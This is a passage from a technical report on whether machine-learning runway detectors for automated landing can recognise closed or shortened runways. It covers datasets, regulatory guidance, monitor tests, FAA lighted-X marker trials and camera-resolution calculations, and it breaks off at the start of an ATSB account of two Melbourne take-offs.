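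The flight tests provide no evidence on this point. The monitors were not finished in March 2021, so Daedalean flew with out-of-distribution detection switched off. Balduzzi and colleagues also did not publish an evaluation of the runway detector's monitor, because they considered it similar to the one they had tested. A monitor on that detector would have the best chance of catching a closed runway early.

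### Runway status in later designs

Bougacha and colleagues define their ODD in more detail than most, but none of its conditions concerns whether the runway is open. They also limit pitch to between 15 degrees nose-down and 5 degrees nose-up, and roll to 30 degrees either way at long range, narrowing to 10 degrees near the runway.

These limits also determine the labels. For each runway that could appear in an image, the labelling software checks whether the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone and within the attitude limits. If so, it labels the runway as inside the ODD. When two parallel runways both pass, both get the label, even if one was closed when the satellite or simulator designer captured the airport. A detector trained on these labels learns to treat any runway with the right shape and position as a valid target.

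*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* demonstrates a method that could expose the problem, using the earlier version of the same dataset. Engineers write one ODD for the whole system and another for the images, then translate each system-level constraint into image properties they can verify in the data.

Only part of the constraint "the runway must be open" can be translated into a property of the image, for instance that no closed-runway cross is visible. The rest, which covers closures without a cross, has no counterpart in the image. An engineer who followed the method strictly would discover that no dataset can satisfy the whole constraint and would have to pass the remainder to another component. The method helps only if somebody writes the constraint down at the start.

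Airbus has said less in public about its newest system, the Vision Landing Application, which it showed at the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026. According to Military Aerospace's *Airbus demonstrates AI-powered Vision Landing Application for future flight operations*, onboard cameras and software identify runway features and calculate the aircraft's position, giving crews and aircraft systems an additional source of navigation data. The article does not cover runway closures or the conditions under which the system may operate.

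It does describe the long-term goal of automated landing at airports without advanced navigation equipment. Many of these are likely to be small airports, where closure markings and recorded broadcasts are more often missing. So the airports that would gain most from a camera system may also have the fewest other warnings of a closure.

The runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues analysed starts work only after touchdown, when it is too late to reject the runway. It has three cameras, one at the nose and one on each wing. Extra cameras protect against a broken lens or a fault in one channel, but all three would capture the same closed runway. Adding cameras to an approach system would have the same limitation.

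### What regulators ask for outside the ODD

In April 2021, EASA published its first guidance on machine learning, a concept paper on systems that assist a human. It used Daedalean's landing system as a worked example. EASA intended the paper to help companies prepare for approval until the agency had formal rules.

The W-shaped process, which EASA and Daedalean had worked out the year before, requires developers to identify the operating space, justify that they have done so correctly, and design methods to check whether an input belongs to it. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that a network may behave in any way outside that space, so the system should then report that its performance is no longer guaranteed.

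Applied strictly, these steps would cover closures. If the limits allow only active runways, a closed runway is outside the operating space, and the system needs a way to recognise that. But the steps don't require developers to include a limit such as "active" in the parameters, and a system can pass every check on its listed parameters even if the list is incomplete.

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, was at an earlier stage in 2021. It was formed in 2019, when they merged their artificial intelligence groups, and had more than 500 members. In April 2021 it published a statement of concerns comparing machine learning with existing standards. Technical reports on how to select, build and certify machine learning systems were planned for later.

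In the United States, Paul and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that existing certification standards may not be adequate for machine learning. They reported that the FAA and NASA were considering an alternative route based on three "overarching properties". Intent means that the defined function is what the aircraft and its users need. Correctness means that the system performs that function under foreseeable operating conditions, and innocuity means that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. Like the 2021 report, their work is research and does not represent FAA policy.

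Under this approach, a landing system could fail on intent before anyone tests a network. If its defined function is to guide an aircraft to the runway in the image, it can do that perfectly on a closed runway. If the function is to guide an aircraft to a runway where landing is permitted, the developer has to show where the system gets information about permission to land. Closures are also foreseeable operating conditions, since airports plan most of them and announce them in advance.

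## What runway datasets contain and what detectors have been tested on

Whether a network can cope with an altered runway depends largely on its training images. Companies keep most of theirs private, but several research groups have published large sets, and many published tests of runway detectors use one of them. The descriptions of the three best-documented sets, LARD, LARD 2.0 and BARS, do not mention closed or shortened runways. Only the LARD 2.0 description mentions repainting, once, as a reason why stored runway corner positions can be inaccurate.

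### The public datasets

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection; Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) consists mainly of images from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery as a camera would see it from a chosen position. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways. The test set has about 2,200 synthetic images of 79 other runways and 103 hand-labelled frames from real landing videos.

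The team limited the task to runways with a piano, in clear daylight, with nothing covering any part of the runway. As in LARD 2.0, the piano condition can exclude displaced thresholds. The last condition, if read strictly, would exclude a runway with lorries parked on it. The real videos don't add any closed runways, because they show commercial aircraft landing, so every runway in them was open to that aircraft at the time.

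For *BARS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) captured 10,256 images in the flight simulator X-Plane, at about 40 airports in about 15 countries, in different weather and at different times of day. They removed near-duplicates and images in which the runway was too far away to label. The labels outline the runway, the threshold stripes and the aiming-point markings separately, which would be useful for studying moved thresholds, but BARS contains none.

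The BARS labelling method relies on markings staying in the same place. An annotator outlines everything in one image of a runway, and software calculates the relative positions of the markings. In other images of that runway, the annotator outlines a single item, such as the runway, and the software fills in the rest. This works for simulator scenery, which doesn't change between images. With real footage from before and after a threshold moved, the software would draw the stripes and aiming points in their old places.

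The Runway Landing Dataset, released with *VALNet* (2024), a network that outlines runways, also comes mainly from X-Plane. Bougacha and colleagues describe it as covering full landing sequences in varied weather. Another dataset, RDD5000, appears in *Joint airport runway segmentation and line detection via multi-task learning* (2025). The network in that paper produced outlines that overlapped the true ones by 95 to 97 per cent at different airports and in conditions such as night, smog and mountainous terrain. All these datasets vary in light, weather and landscape, but they show runways in their normal state.

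Daedalean's private collection is larger and mostly real. Balduzzi and colleagues report more than 200,000 labelled photographs and 30,000 synthetic images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Trained annotators spent about 20 seconds finding and marking the runways in each frame. Unless their instructions covered closures, they would presumably have marked a closed runway like any other.

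### How the LARD 2.0 team cleaned its images

LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images from five sources. Three are virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS), which drape satellite pictures over a terrain model. The other two are the simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator.

Bougacha and colleagues started with the 300 busiest airports in the world and dropped 40 because the runway imagery was too poor, which left about 980 runways. To find the exact corners of each runway in each source, they placed a virtual camera above every threshold, pointing straight down, and took a picture with the piano (the threshold stripes) near the centre. A reviewer could discard any picture in which the runway was not visible or lacked specific threshold markings. A network trained on 500 hand-labelled pianos then located the stripes in the remaining pictures, and software converted the bottom corners of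 the stripes into geographic coordinates.

With the corners fixed, the team generated 30 images of each runway in each source, ten in each of three distance bands. That should have given nearly 150,000 images, but the finished set is about a quarter smaller, and the Bing Maps part lost about two-fifths. In some rejected images, the camera was inside a hillside. Others showed runways with implausibly uneven surfaces or "heavily degraded or missing" markings. The team did not publish how many images it rejected for each reason.

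These rules sensibly keep smeared satellite tiles out of the benchmark, but a runway under repair can fail the same checks. The table applies the published rules to each kind of temporary change. Its entries are inferences, since the team reports no such cases.

| State of the runway in the source imagery | Stripes at the surveyed threshold | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with no marking | Present | Kept and labelled as an ordinary runway |
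| Closed, with a cross on or near the numbers | Present | Kept and labelled as ordinary, unless a reviewer objects to the cross |
| Shortened, or threshold displaced, with old markings removed | Absent | Discarded for missing markings |
| Threshold displaced, with old markings still faintly visible | Faint | Discarded, or kept with its corners at the old threshold |
| Open, with construction alongside | Present | Kept |

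The rules would therefore tend to remove images with displaced thresholds and keep images of closed runways. A detector trained on the remaining images would not learn to handle displaced thresholds and would learn to accept any closed runway as valid. The images the team discarded would be a good place to start looking for real pictures of altered runways.

### Runways frozen at one date

A satellite image shows a runway as it was on the day the image was taken, and simulator scenery shows it as a designer drew it. Each LARD 2.0 scenario includes a date and time, but these control the sunlight and leave the pavement as it was in the source.

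Suppose, for illustration, that each runway is visibly closed or altered for four days a year, about 1 per cent of the time. A single snapshot of 980 runways would include about ten that were closed or altered. At 30 images per runway, that makes about 300 of the nearly 30,000 images from that source before cleaning, and no label would identify them.

The three virtual globes may hold pictures of the same runway taken in different years. If the threshold moved a short distance in between, LARD 2.0 could contain the runway with the threshold in both positions, each labelled correctly, because the team calibrated every source separately. If the threshold moved several hundred metres, its stripes would probably have fallen outside the overhead picture, and the reviewer would have discarded that picture.

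The original LARD generator is more exposed to such changes. Someone records the four corners of each runway once, and software projects them into every image of it, about 450 for each training runway. If Google updates its imagery after a threshold moves, newly generated images will show the new layout with the old corner labels. A network trained on those images would learn to mark the threshold in its old position.

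### What the published scores measure

Researchers usually score a detector by comparing its box with the true one. The overlap is

IoU = area the two boxes share / area the two boxes cover together

so identical boxes score 1. A test counts a detection as correct if the IoU reaches a set limit, often 0.5. Average precision (mAP) then combines two things: how many detections are correct and how many of the runways the detector finds.

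None of these measures depends on whether a runway is open. If a closed runway has an ordinary label in the test set, boxing it counts as a correct detection and rejecting it counts as a miss. A high score on such data is therefore not evidence that a detector handles closed runways safely.

The cross-source tests in LARD 2.0 come closest to measuring the effect of changed appearance. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven copies of YOLOv11, a widely used object detector, with identical settings but different images. They trained five copies on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all the sources. They then tested each copy on images from every source, at airports not in the training set.

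The copy of the detector trained on all the image sources did best on average. The copy trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on all the others, which Bougacha and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the simulator's runway models and textures. This is a concern for users of BARS and the Runway Landing Dataset, which both rely largely on X-Plane. Copies trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps, which both use flat satellite pictures, did fairly well on each other's images. Google Earth was the best single source, probably because it combines satellite pictures with three-dimensional buildings.

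The scenarios are the same in all five sources, so the differences come mainly from rendering. Rendering changes the texture of the whole picture, whereas a cross or a new threshold bar changes only a small part of it, so the results don't directly show how detectors would handle closures. They may even be misleading about safety, because a detector that has learned from varied sources to ignore surface differences might also ignore a cross.

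Another of the team's experiments shows how hard it can be to train a detector to ignore certain runways. They trained a YOLOv8 detector whose only targets were runways for which the aircraft was inside the approach limits. On 53,610 such runways in the test images, it scored an mAP of 0.967 at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The same images contained 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the limits. The detector still found 4,632 of these, or 57 per cent, although such runways had not been targets in training. A second detector, trained with both groups as targets, found 7,808.

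Leaving closed runways unlabelled might therefore reduce detections without preventing them. The comparison is imperfect, because a slightly wrong approach angle is nearly invisible in a picture, while a cross is a distinct shape once the aircraft is close enough for it to be visible. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Methods and Results*, a student project that used the Runway Landing Dataset and BARS, most false detections were likewise real runways missing from the labels, either very distant ones or a second runway at the same airport.

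### Tests with degraded images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on 6,410 LARD images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, both unaltered and deliberately degraded. With a strict overlap threshold of 0.7, the detector made errors on 20 per cent of the unaltered images.

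They then made copies with five kinds of damage (excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise), each at three strengths. Errors rose to 29 per cent in the heaviest fog, 60 per cent in the brightest images and 82 per cent with the strongest noise. These disturbances resemble weather and camera faults, but none of them changes the markings on the runway.

The team also tested three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach limits. Another rejected images with extreme overall brightness, saturation, amount of edges or entropy, a measure of complexity. The last rejected detections whose internal network signals differed from those of correct detections in training. On unaltered images, the three together caught about half the errors, but they also rejected correct detections in 31 per cent of all images.

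The whole-image monitor was very effective against strong damage and rejected nearly every image with noise. Like Daedalean's image checks, it would be poor at detecting closures, because a distant cross barely changes the averages for the whole image. The monitor of internal signals might in principle do better, but only if the network responds to the cross, and Dario and colleagues did not test that case.

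Valentin and colleagues tested the next step, finding the corners, on LARD images that they had cropped around the runway. They did not test whether their network could tell if a runway was a valid target. The best version placed the corners with an average error of half a pixel in a crop 224 pixels across.

That is precise enough to tell an old threshold from a new one. When an aircraft is 2,000 metres from a 3,000-metre runway, a 600-metre displacement takes up nearly two-fifths of the runway's height in the image. It is unclear which of the two thresholds the network would choose, and testing on a dataset where every runway has only one threshold cannot show this.

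### Evidence from Daedalean's trial

During Daedalean's flights in Florida, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway while the aircraft was cruising between airports. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, the bridges made the river look like a runway with a threshold and a far end.

The river's two long edges, with a line across each end, were enough for the detector to report a runway, at least briefly and with the out-of-distribution monitor switched off. A closed runway has all of those features, and real markings as well. The network might also mistake a temporary threshold bar for the end of the runway, because the bar crosses the runway much as a bridge crosses a river, but one river is far too little evidence to rely on.

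The company's tests on unfamiliar runways are relevant to repainting. In one set of results, partway through training, the network's median error in the threshold's position was 1.6 pixels on held-back images of runways it had trained on and 17.3 pixels on runways it had never seen. It also underestimated its errors on the unseen runways, where only 27 per cent of the threshold errors fell within the standard deviation it predicted, when about 68 per cent should have.

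Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised some aspects of its training runways. They suggested collecting more runways, simplifying the model or varying the training images more heavily. Memorisation could be a particular problem when a familiar runway changes. If the network has learned where a threshold lies relative to nearby taxiways and buildings, it may keep marking that place after the operator has moved the threshold. An airport that the engineers know well and where the system has always performed well could therefore be one of the riskier places to use it during construction.

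Daedalean also flipped training images left to right to add variety, which may affect how the network treats markings. Runway numbers come out backwards in a flipped image, so learning to read them would have helped the network little in training. Pilots can tell where the runway now begins when the numbers are repeated beyond a temporary threshold bar, but the network may not be able to use them.

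Besides the test with small blurred squares, Balduzzi and colleagues blurred larger regions throughout approaches to airfields at Brno in the Czech Republic, Buochs in Switzerland and Valkaria in Florida. They blurred the whole image, then only the runway, then everything except the runway. Blurring the runway nearly always did much more harm than blurring the background, as the designers had hoped. Balduzzi's team singled out a few stretches for further study, such as 20 seconds of the glide-path results for the Florida approach.

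This is reassuring about which parts of the image the network uses, but blurring only removes information. A cross adds a sharp new shape, and a displaced threshold puts a familiar shape in an unfamiliar place. With little extra work, an engineer could use the same software to test both by drawing a cross or a white bar over a patch instead of blurring it, then recording how far the calculated position moves.

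### Tests with crosses, vehicles and barriers

Searches of a large preprint archive found no test of a forward-looking detector on closed-runway crosses, runway works, out-of-distribution runway images, or runways with vehicles or aircraft on them. Such tests may exist in journals or company files.

The nearest result, *Deep4Air* (2020), presents a network that uses airport cameras on the ground to detect and track aircraft on runways and taxiways. It estimates their speed and separation to warn controllers of a possible runway incursion, meaning an aircraft or vehicle on a runway where it should not be. This is weak evidence that detection would work from an approaching aircraft, because a ground camera has a fixed view of the same pavement all day from much closer. From the air, the background changes constantly, and a vehicle on the runway may cover only a few pixels until late in the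 descent.

### An experiment with paired images

The missing experiment would compare images of the same runway, from the same position and in the same light, with only the state of the runway changed. LARD 2.0 already provides much of what this requires, because one scenario file can produce the same view in several rendering tools. The remaining work is to edit the scenery.

| Variable | Settings |
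|---|---|
| Closure marking | Yellow crosses on the numbers; white crosses along the runway; lighted X |
| Threshold | Moved by 100, 300 or 600 metres, with bar and arrows |
| Old markings | Removed cleanly; removed with a visible outline; left in place |
| Objects | None; barricades at taxiways; vehicles beside or on the runway |
| Distance | The three LARD 2.0 bands, from 6,000 to 280 metres |
| Light | Midday, low sun, night with runway lights on |
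| Familiarity | Runway in the training set; runway never seen |

An unmarked closure needs no test images, because the runway would look the same open or closed. Testing a detector on images with an added closure cross requires a control edit, such as a patch of fresh asphalt about the size of the cross. If the detector reacts as strongly to the patch as to the cross, it is responding to the editing or the change in texture rather than recognising a closure.

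For closures, the main measure is how often the detector finds the runway in each version. Let b be the number of runways it finds only when they are open, and c the number it finds only when they are closed. A standard test for paired results, McNemar's test, uses

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats a value above 3.84 as unlikely to be chance. If 30 runways disappear when closed and 5 appear only when closed, the value is about 18, a clear effect. That would still leave open whether the effect is large enough to be useful. If the detector found 400 runways when open and 375 when closed, the cross would make a measurable difference and almost no practical one.

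For moved thresholds, the position that the network marks can go on a simple scale:

r = (marked position − old threshold) / (new threshold − old threshold)

An r of 0 means the network marked the old threshold, and 1 means it marked the new one. Values near 0.5 would confirm that the network can average the two. Plotting r against distance would show whether the network switches between them during the descent, and how high the aircraft is when it does.

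The researchers should also record the network's reported uncertainty and how any monitors respond. To compare monitors fairly, they would first set each one to reject the same share of ordinary images, say 5 per cent, and then count how many altered images it rejects. Otherwise a monitor could look good by rejecting nearly everything, as the whole-image monitor did in heavy fog.

The runway should be the unit of analysis, because images of one runway are so alike that 30 of them provide little more evidence than one. The half of LARD 2.0's airports outside the training set have roughly 490 runways. Even if a detector correctly rejected the closed version of every one in the experiment, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/490, or about 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. That would be far too high for the detector to be the only safeguard on an aircraft without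 a pilot.

Synthetic images would need to be checked against real ones, preferably from an airport with a long closure. Going by Daedalean's figures, a 90-second approach filmed at 6 frames a second gives 540 images. Ten approaches during the works and ten after reopening would produce 10,800 images, which an annotator could label in about 60 hours. If a parallel runway stayed open, the aircraft could collect many of the images during normal approaches to it.

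## Flight trials of closure markers, and what a camera could resolve

Since the early 1980s, the FAA has tested how well pilots can see lights that mark a closed runway. The trials involved pilots rather than cameras, but they are a useful benchmark for runway detectors because a short calculation shows how much of the same marker a camera could resolve.

### From red strobes to a lighted X

An early idea was to put red filters on runway end identifier lights, the pair of strobes beside some thresholds. Castle, in *Evaluation of Color-Coded Runway End Identify Fully and Partially Closed Runways*, found that red strobes in their standard position would not give enough warning in daytime to stop pilots landing on the closed area. They did help draw attention to it when they were on or right beside the closed pavement and crews could also see the ordinary crosses. Castle judged that any flashing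 light of similar intensity would work just as well.

Aircraft had landed on runways that airports had closed for maintenance or snow clearing. In *Development of a Visual Aid to Indicate Temporary Runway Closure*, Marinelli (1987) set out to develop a better warning for pilots. The FAA's airport standards office wanted a device that was conspicuous from the air, even with the runway lights on, and hard to confuse with other airport lights. It also had to be visible from any point half a mile from the threshold, work at night in visibility down to 3 miles, and be quick to set up. Marinelli's group added that pilots should understand it without instruction and that small airports should be able to build it from standard parts.

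Single red lights did not meet the first requirement, so the group tried a shape instead. The final prototype was an upright X on a trailer, with 14-foot (4.3-metre) arms and nine white 150-watt spotlights that pulsed three seconds on and one second off. Pilots noticed the device much earlier when its lights pulsed than when they were steady. Coloured filters only dimmed the lights.

Fifteen pilots flew approaches to the X, which stood on the runway numbers while the runway edge lights were on. The pilots ranged from low-time private pilots to FAA test pilots, and they flew aircraft ranging from single-engine types to a Boeing 727. Marinelli told them only that a lighting system was under test. On average they noticed the X 5.5 nautical miles (10 kilometres) out and understood its message at 1.5 to 2.3 nautical miles. All 15 took it to mean "do not land". Fourteen said the time left for a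 straight-in go-around was adequate, and one said it was more than adequate.

At full power at night, glare from the lamps hid the shape, and the group had to cut the voltage to a third. The device also failed the half-mile requirement because it could not shine in every direction. Nobody tested it in the poorest visibility on the list. Marinelli proposed that future markers be noticeable at 5 nautical miles and recognisable as an X at 1.5. The FAA reused the 1.5-mile figure in its latest tests.

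### Sixteen pilots at Cape May

Glare became a problem again with LED markers. *Maximum Luminous Intensity of LED-lighted X signs for Airport Runways* (Ohno, Litorja and Miller, 2024) reports that pilots found them too bright and had difficulty recognising the X. In a laboratory test, 20 pilots viewed a scale model in a darkened room. The best night settings were about 100 candelas (the unit of light intensity in a given direction) for LEDs and 300 for incandescent lamps, compared with the FAA's minimum of 2,000.

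King, Gorman and colleagues (2026) checked these results in flight in *Lighted X Runway Closure Marker*, as part of the FAA's response after an airliner nearly landed on a taxiway at San Francisco in 2017. Ground trials had already cut 88 possible configurations to 33. In March 2024, 16 flight instructors aged 22 to 79 flew eight small Cessnas, two to an aircraft, towards four markers side by side on a taxiway at Cape May Airport in New Jersey. The markers had 20-foot or 28-foot arms, with one incandescent and one LED version of each size. Because the arms are diagonal, the markers stood about 14 and 20 feet (4.3 and 6.1 metres) high.

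Each pilot read the distance from a tablet when they first noticed a light and again when they recognised an X. The table gives the average distances in nautical miles, written as "noticed/recognised".

| Light and intensity | 20 ft incandescent | 20 ft LED | 28 ft incandescent | 28 ft LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, 35,000 candelas | 3.0 / 2.2 | 3.1 / 2.0 | 3.3 / 2.5 | 3.8 / 2.8 |
| Day, 70,000 candelas | 7.2 / 3.6 | 7.3 / 4.0 | 6.9 / 4.1 | 6.8 / 4.2 |
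| Night, 500 candelas | 5.0 / 2.9 | 5.8 / 2.3 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 7.7 / 3.1 |
| Night, 1,000 candelas | 9.0 / 3.0 | 8.6 / 1.7 | 8.9 / 5.1 | 8.5 / 3.5 |
| Night, 2,000 candelas | 9.9 / 2.7 | 10.7 / 3.1 | 11.0 / 3.7 | 11.0 / 3.2 |

Every average recognition distance exceeded the 1.5-mile requirement, although the 20-foot LED marker at 1,000 candelas only just did. The larger markers were easier to recognise in almost every condition, and in a direct daytime comparison of the two LED sizes, 12 of the 16 pilots preferred the larger. At night, pilots recognised the 28-foot incandescent marker from farthest away at every intensity. Several pilots said its amber tone stood out from the other airport lights better than the white of the LEDs.

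The effect of intensity in daylight is harder to interpret. Light from a lamp falls off with the square of the distance, so doubling the lamp's intensity should extend the range at which a pilot can notice it by at most 41 per cent against the same background. In the trial the range roughly doubled, so something else must have differed between the two sets of flights. The sun's position is a plausible cause. When King and colleagues repeated some tests at another time of day, pilots noticed the smaller markers at nearly twice the distance if the sun was not in their line of sight. The gain was moderate for the 28-foot LED marker and for recognising the shape.

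Practice may also have helped, since one pilot said the marker became easier to find once the crew knew where to look. The flight pattern could also have capped some figures, because aircraft joined the final leg 12 miles out on their first approach and closer in on later ones. Averages can also hide failures, as when one pilot noted that the copilot never saw the dimmest 20-foot incandescent marker at night.

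King and colleagues recommend 28-foot markers at 35,000 to 70,000 candelas by day and 1,000 to 2,000 by night. For LEDs, they recommend flashing 1.5 seconds on and 1.5 off by day, and 1 second on and 0.5 off by night. The flash rates have the weakest support because pilots compared each LED marker with an incandescent one flashing 2.5 seconds on and 2.5 off, so their preferences could have reflected the type of lamp as well as the flash rate.

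The night intensities are several times higher than the best settings in the laboratory, and King and colleagues attribute the difference to the ambient light around a real airport. The 2007 specification for lighted markers was still active in May 2026, according to the FAA's *Series 150 Advisory Circulars (ACs) for Airport Projects*.

### How many pixels a marker fills

The camera that Bougacha and colleagues simulated for LARD 2.0 has a focal length f of about 887 pixels. The flat closed-runway cross has arms 60 feet long and 10 feet wide, which cross at right angles. Set diagonally, it spans (60 + 10) × cos 45° = 49.5 feet, or about 15 metres, both across the runway and along it. Its size in the image is

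width ≈ f × 15 / d

height ≈ f × 15 × h / d²

where d is the distance to the cross and h the height of the aircraft. The extra factor h/d in the second formula comes from the shallow viewing angle, which squashes anything lying on the ground. On the 3-degree path used earlier, aimed 305 metres beyond the threshold, h = (d + 305) × tan 3°. If the cross lies close to the threshold, then at 6,000 metres the aircraft is 330 metres up, and

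width ≈ 887 × 15 / 6,000 ≈ 2.2 pixels

height ≈ 887 × 15 × 330 / 6,000² ≈ 0.12 pixels

An upright marker faces the camera, so perspective does not foreshorten it, and its height in pixels is f times its real height divided by d.

| Distance before threshold | Aircraft height | Flat cross, width × height in pixels | 20 ft lighted X, pixels each way | 28 ft lighted X, pixels each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
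| 6,000 m | 330 m | 2.2 × 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2,778 m (1.5 nautical miles) | 162 m | 4.8 × 0.28 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 2,000 m | 121 m | 6.7 × 0.40 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 900 m | 63 m | 15 × 1.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 280 m | 31 m | 48 × 5.2 | 14 | 19 |

A marker must span at least three rows of pixels to look like an X, with the arms apart in the top and bottom rows and crossing in the middle one. The flat cross reaches three rows about 410 metres before the threshold, the 20-foot lighted X at about 1,260 metres and the 28-foot version at about 1,800. A practical detector would probably need more rows, so these distances are optimistic.

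Before that point the flat cross only tints the pixels it touches. Its arms fill about 45 per cent of the square they span, so at 2,000 metres yellow paint would contribute less than a fifth of the light in those pixels. The cross also lies on white runway numbers 60 feet long, so the network has to distinguish a faint yellow smear from a faint white one.

The pilots recognized the X at a much smaller apparent size. Across all conditions at Cape May, their average recognition distances correspond to an X covering 0.5 to 1.2 pixels of a LARD 2.0 image. Marinelli's smaller prototype would have covered 0.6 to 1.0 pixels at the distances where its meaning was clear. One pixel in these images spans nearly 4 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), while a healthy eye can separate details about 1 arcminute apart. The trial distances therefore cannot serve as estimates for this camera, which would have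 to be several times closer.

### Time left for a go-around

The usual minimum height for deciding whether to land from a basic instrument approach is 200 feet (61 metres). On the path above, an aircraft reaches that height about 860 metres before the threshold. At that point the flat cross is 15 pixels wide and one pixel tall, and an airliner flying at 140 knots is 12 seconds from the threshold. By the time the cross is three pixels tall, the airliner is 37 metres up and less than six seconds from the threshold.

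A crew or an autopilot can still go around from 37 metres, but the aircraft keeps sinking briefly while the engines spool up, and there may be people and machinery on the runway. Marinelli doubted that even half a mile would give pilots enough time to react. With the 28-foot lighted X, the camera has its three rows when the aircraft is about 110 metres up and 25 seconds from the threshold. That is a workable margin if the software recognises the marker promptly.

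Speed also matters for the pilots' results. The Cape May pilots flew at about 90 knots and broke off each approach 1.5 nautical miles from the markers. A Cessna at that speed covers the distance in a minute, and an airliner in 39 seconds.

A finer camera would move all these points farther out. The 12-megapixel camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulated for their protection levels spreads the same scene over roughly eight times as many pixels in each direction. With that camera, the flat cross would fill three rows of pixels at about 2,200 metres, when the aircraft is some 130 metres up. So the poor results above come from one choice of lens and sensor, both of which a designer can change.

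### Networks that shrink the image

The extra detail helps only if it reaches the network. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a corner-finding network on LARD 2.0 crops of 224 by 224 pixels. If the runway does not fit into such a crop, their software shrinks the whole image until it does. For their 2025 network, Valentin and colleagues similarly halved images of about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels until the runway fitted.

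For the 1,024-pixel images this costs nothing, because a 45-metre runway is only 142 pixels wide at 280 metres. For a finer camera it sets a ceiling. A cross at the near end of a runway of length R takes up a share of the runway's height in the image equal to

15 × (d + R) / (d × R)

From 2,000 metres away, the cross takes up 1.25 per cent of a 3,000-metre runway's height in the image. If the runway fills all 224 rows, the cross covers 2.8 of them, however good the camera. If the software has just had to halve the image, the cross may cover as few as 1.4. From 900 metres, it covers about 2.4 to 4.9 rows.

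Detectors that process the whole view have a similar limit. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) describes an Airbus network that finds a runway's corners and edge lines in one pass. The team trained it on 6,730 real approach images from 95 airports, taken by day and by night, and scaled every image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Training also used "coarse dropout", which blanks out patches of an image to teach the network to cope with missing detail. That makes sense for finding a partly hidden runway, but it could also teach a network to ignore a cross.

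A designer could avoid the limit by cropping a second patch around the near end of the runway from the original image, at full resolution, and passing it to a separate network that detects only markers. In that patch, a flat cross seen by the 12-megapixel camera from 2,000 metres would be about 55 pixels wide and just over 3 tall.

### What carries over from pilots to cameras

Some of the findings apply to both pilots and cameras. An upright marker has the same advantage over a flat one for both, and a larger marker is easier to recognise at a given distance. The beam also affects both in the same way. King and colleagues used a beam that keeps 49 per cent of its central intensity at 10 degrees off the axis and 19 per cent at 15 degrees. An aircraft within the LARD 2.0 limits, no more than 3 degrees to either side, would receive close to full intensity.

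Flashing catches a pilot's eye, and the pilot remembers the X while it is unlit, but most detectors treat each frame separately. In daytime the recommended LED rhythm leaves the marker off for 1.5 seconds, or nine frames at Daedalean's rate of six frames a second. A detector that had learned to reject a runway with a lit X would find an ordinary runway in those nine frames, and five detections in a row were enough for the tracker in Daedalean's example to lock on. The night rhythm is safer because it leaves the marker off for only three frames. Software can remove the problem by storing any X it finds for the rest of the approach, but each false detection would then cause an unnecessary go-around.

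FAA laboratory experiments confirmed that LED signals look brighter to people than incandescent signals of the same measured intensity, and the FAA puts the ratio at 1.4 to 1.6 for typical LEDs. This effect of LED colour has no direct counterpart in a camera, whose response depends on its sensor and filters. Incandescent lamps emit much of their energy as infrared, which silicon sensors detect unless a filter blocks it, so the lamp that looks brighter to a pilot might look dimmer in a camera image. The amber tone that pilots liked could also help a network, but only if the camera's colour correction does not turn it white.

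At night, an exposure long enough to show unlit pavement will saturate the marker's lamps, and their light will spill into neighbouring pixels until the X becomes a blob. Pilots in both trials had the same complaint, and dimming the marker helped them. A camera can instead alternate long and short exposures and look for markers in the short ones. But if the marker dims its LEDs by switching them on and off very rapidly, a short exposure may fall in a gap and record a dark marker.

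Prior knowledge is the largest difference. Pilots at Cape May knew from their briefing that they would be judging designs for a lighted X that marks closed runways, and they knew which strip of pavement it stood on. They only had to decide when they could make it out. Marinelli's pilots knew less, yet they recognised a marker of about the same apparent size, so the briefing may have helped less than one would expect. Both groups, however, knew what an X on a runway means long before the trials.

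A network learns to use a marking only if its training links that marking to the correct answer. The 2026 work by Valentin and colleagues suggests that the marking can be small. Nearly two-thirds of their images came from airports with parallel runways, so they painted a 7-by-7-pixel block in the corner of each of those images, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. The colour indicates which runway the network should measure. The network's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, which would be hard to achieve if it ignored the colour.

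A cross of similar size would be harder for a detector to pick up than the block, which always sits in the same corner in the same pure colours. The cross's apparent shape changes with distance, its paint fades and gets dirty, and it may be white in one country and yellow in another.

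## Investigations of crews who missed a closure or a shortened runway

Unlike the pilots in the marker trials, crews on ordinary flights often don't know to look for a signal. Accident investigators have worked out what some of these crews missed. None of their aircraft carried a camera landing system, but the investigators recorded what the crews could see and which notices they had on board, so we can judge what a camera, or a check of the notices, might have caught.

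### Two take-offs at Melbourne

The most detailed recent account is the ATSB's *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025). On two nights in September 2023, airliners took off from runway 34 at Melbourne Airport with engine settings chosen for its full 3,657 metres, although the airport had shortened it to 2,089 metres.

The airport operator was working on the area where Melbourne's two runways cross. From 22:35 to 04:35 it closed the northern 1,568 metres of runway 34, which is the far end for aircraft taking off in that direction. A 450-metre safety zone separated the temporary runway end from people and vehicles.

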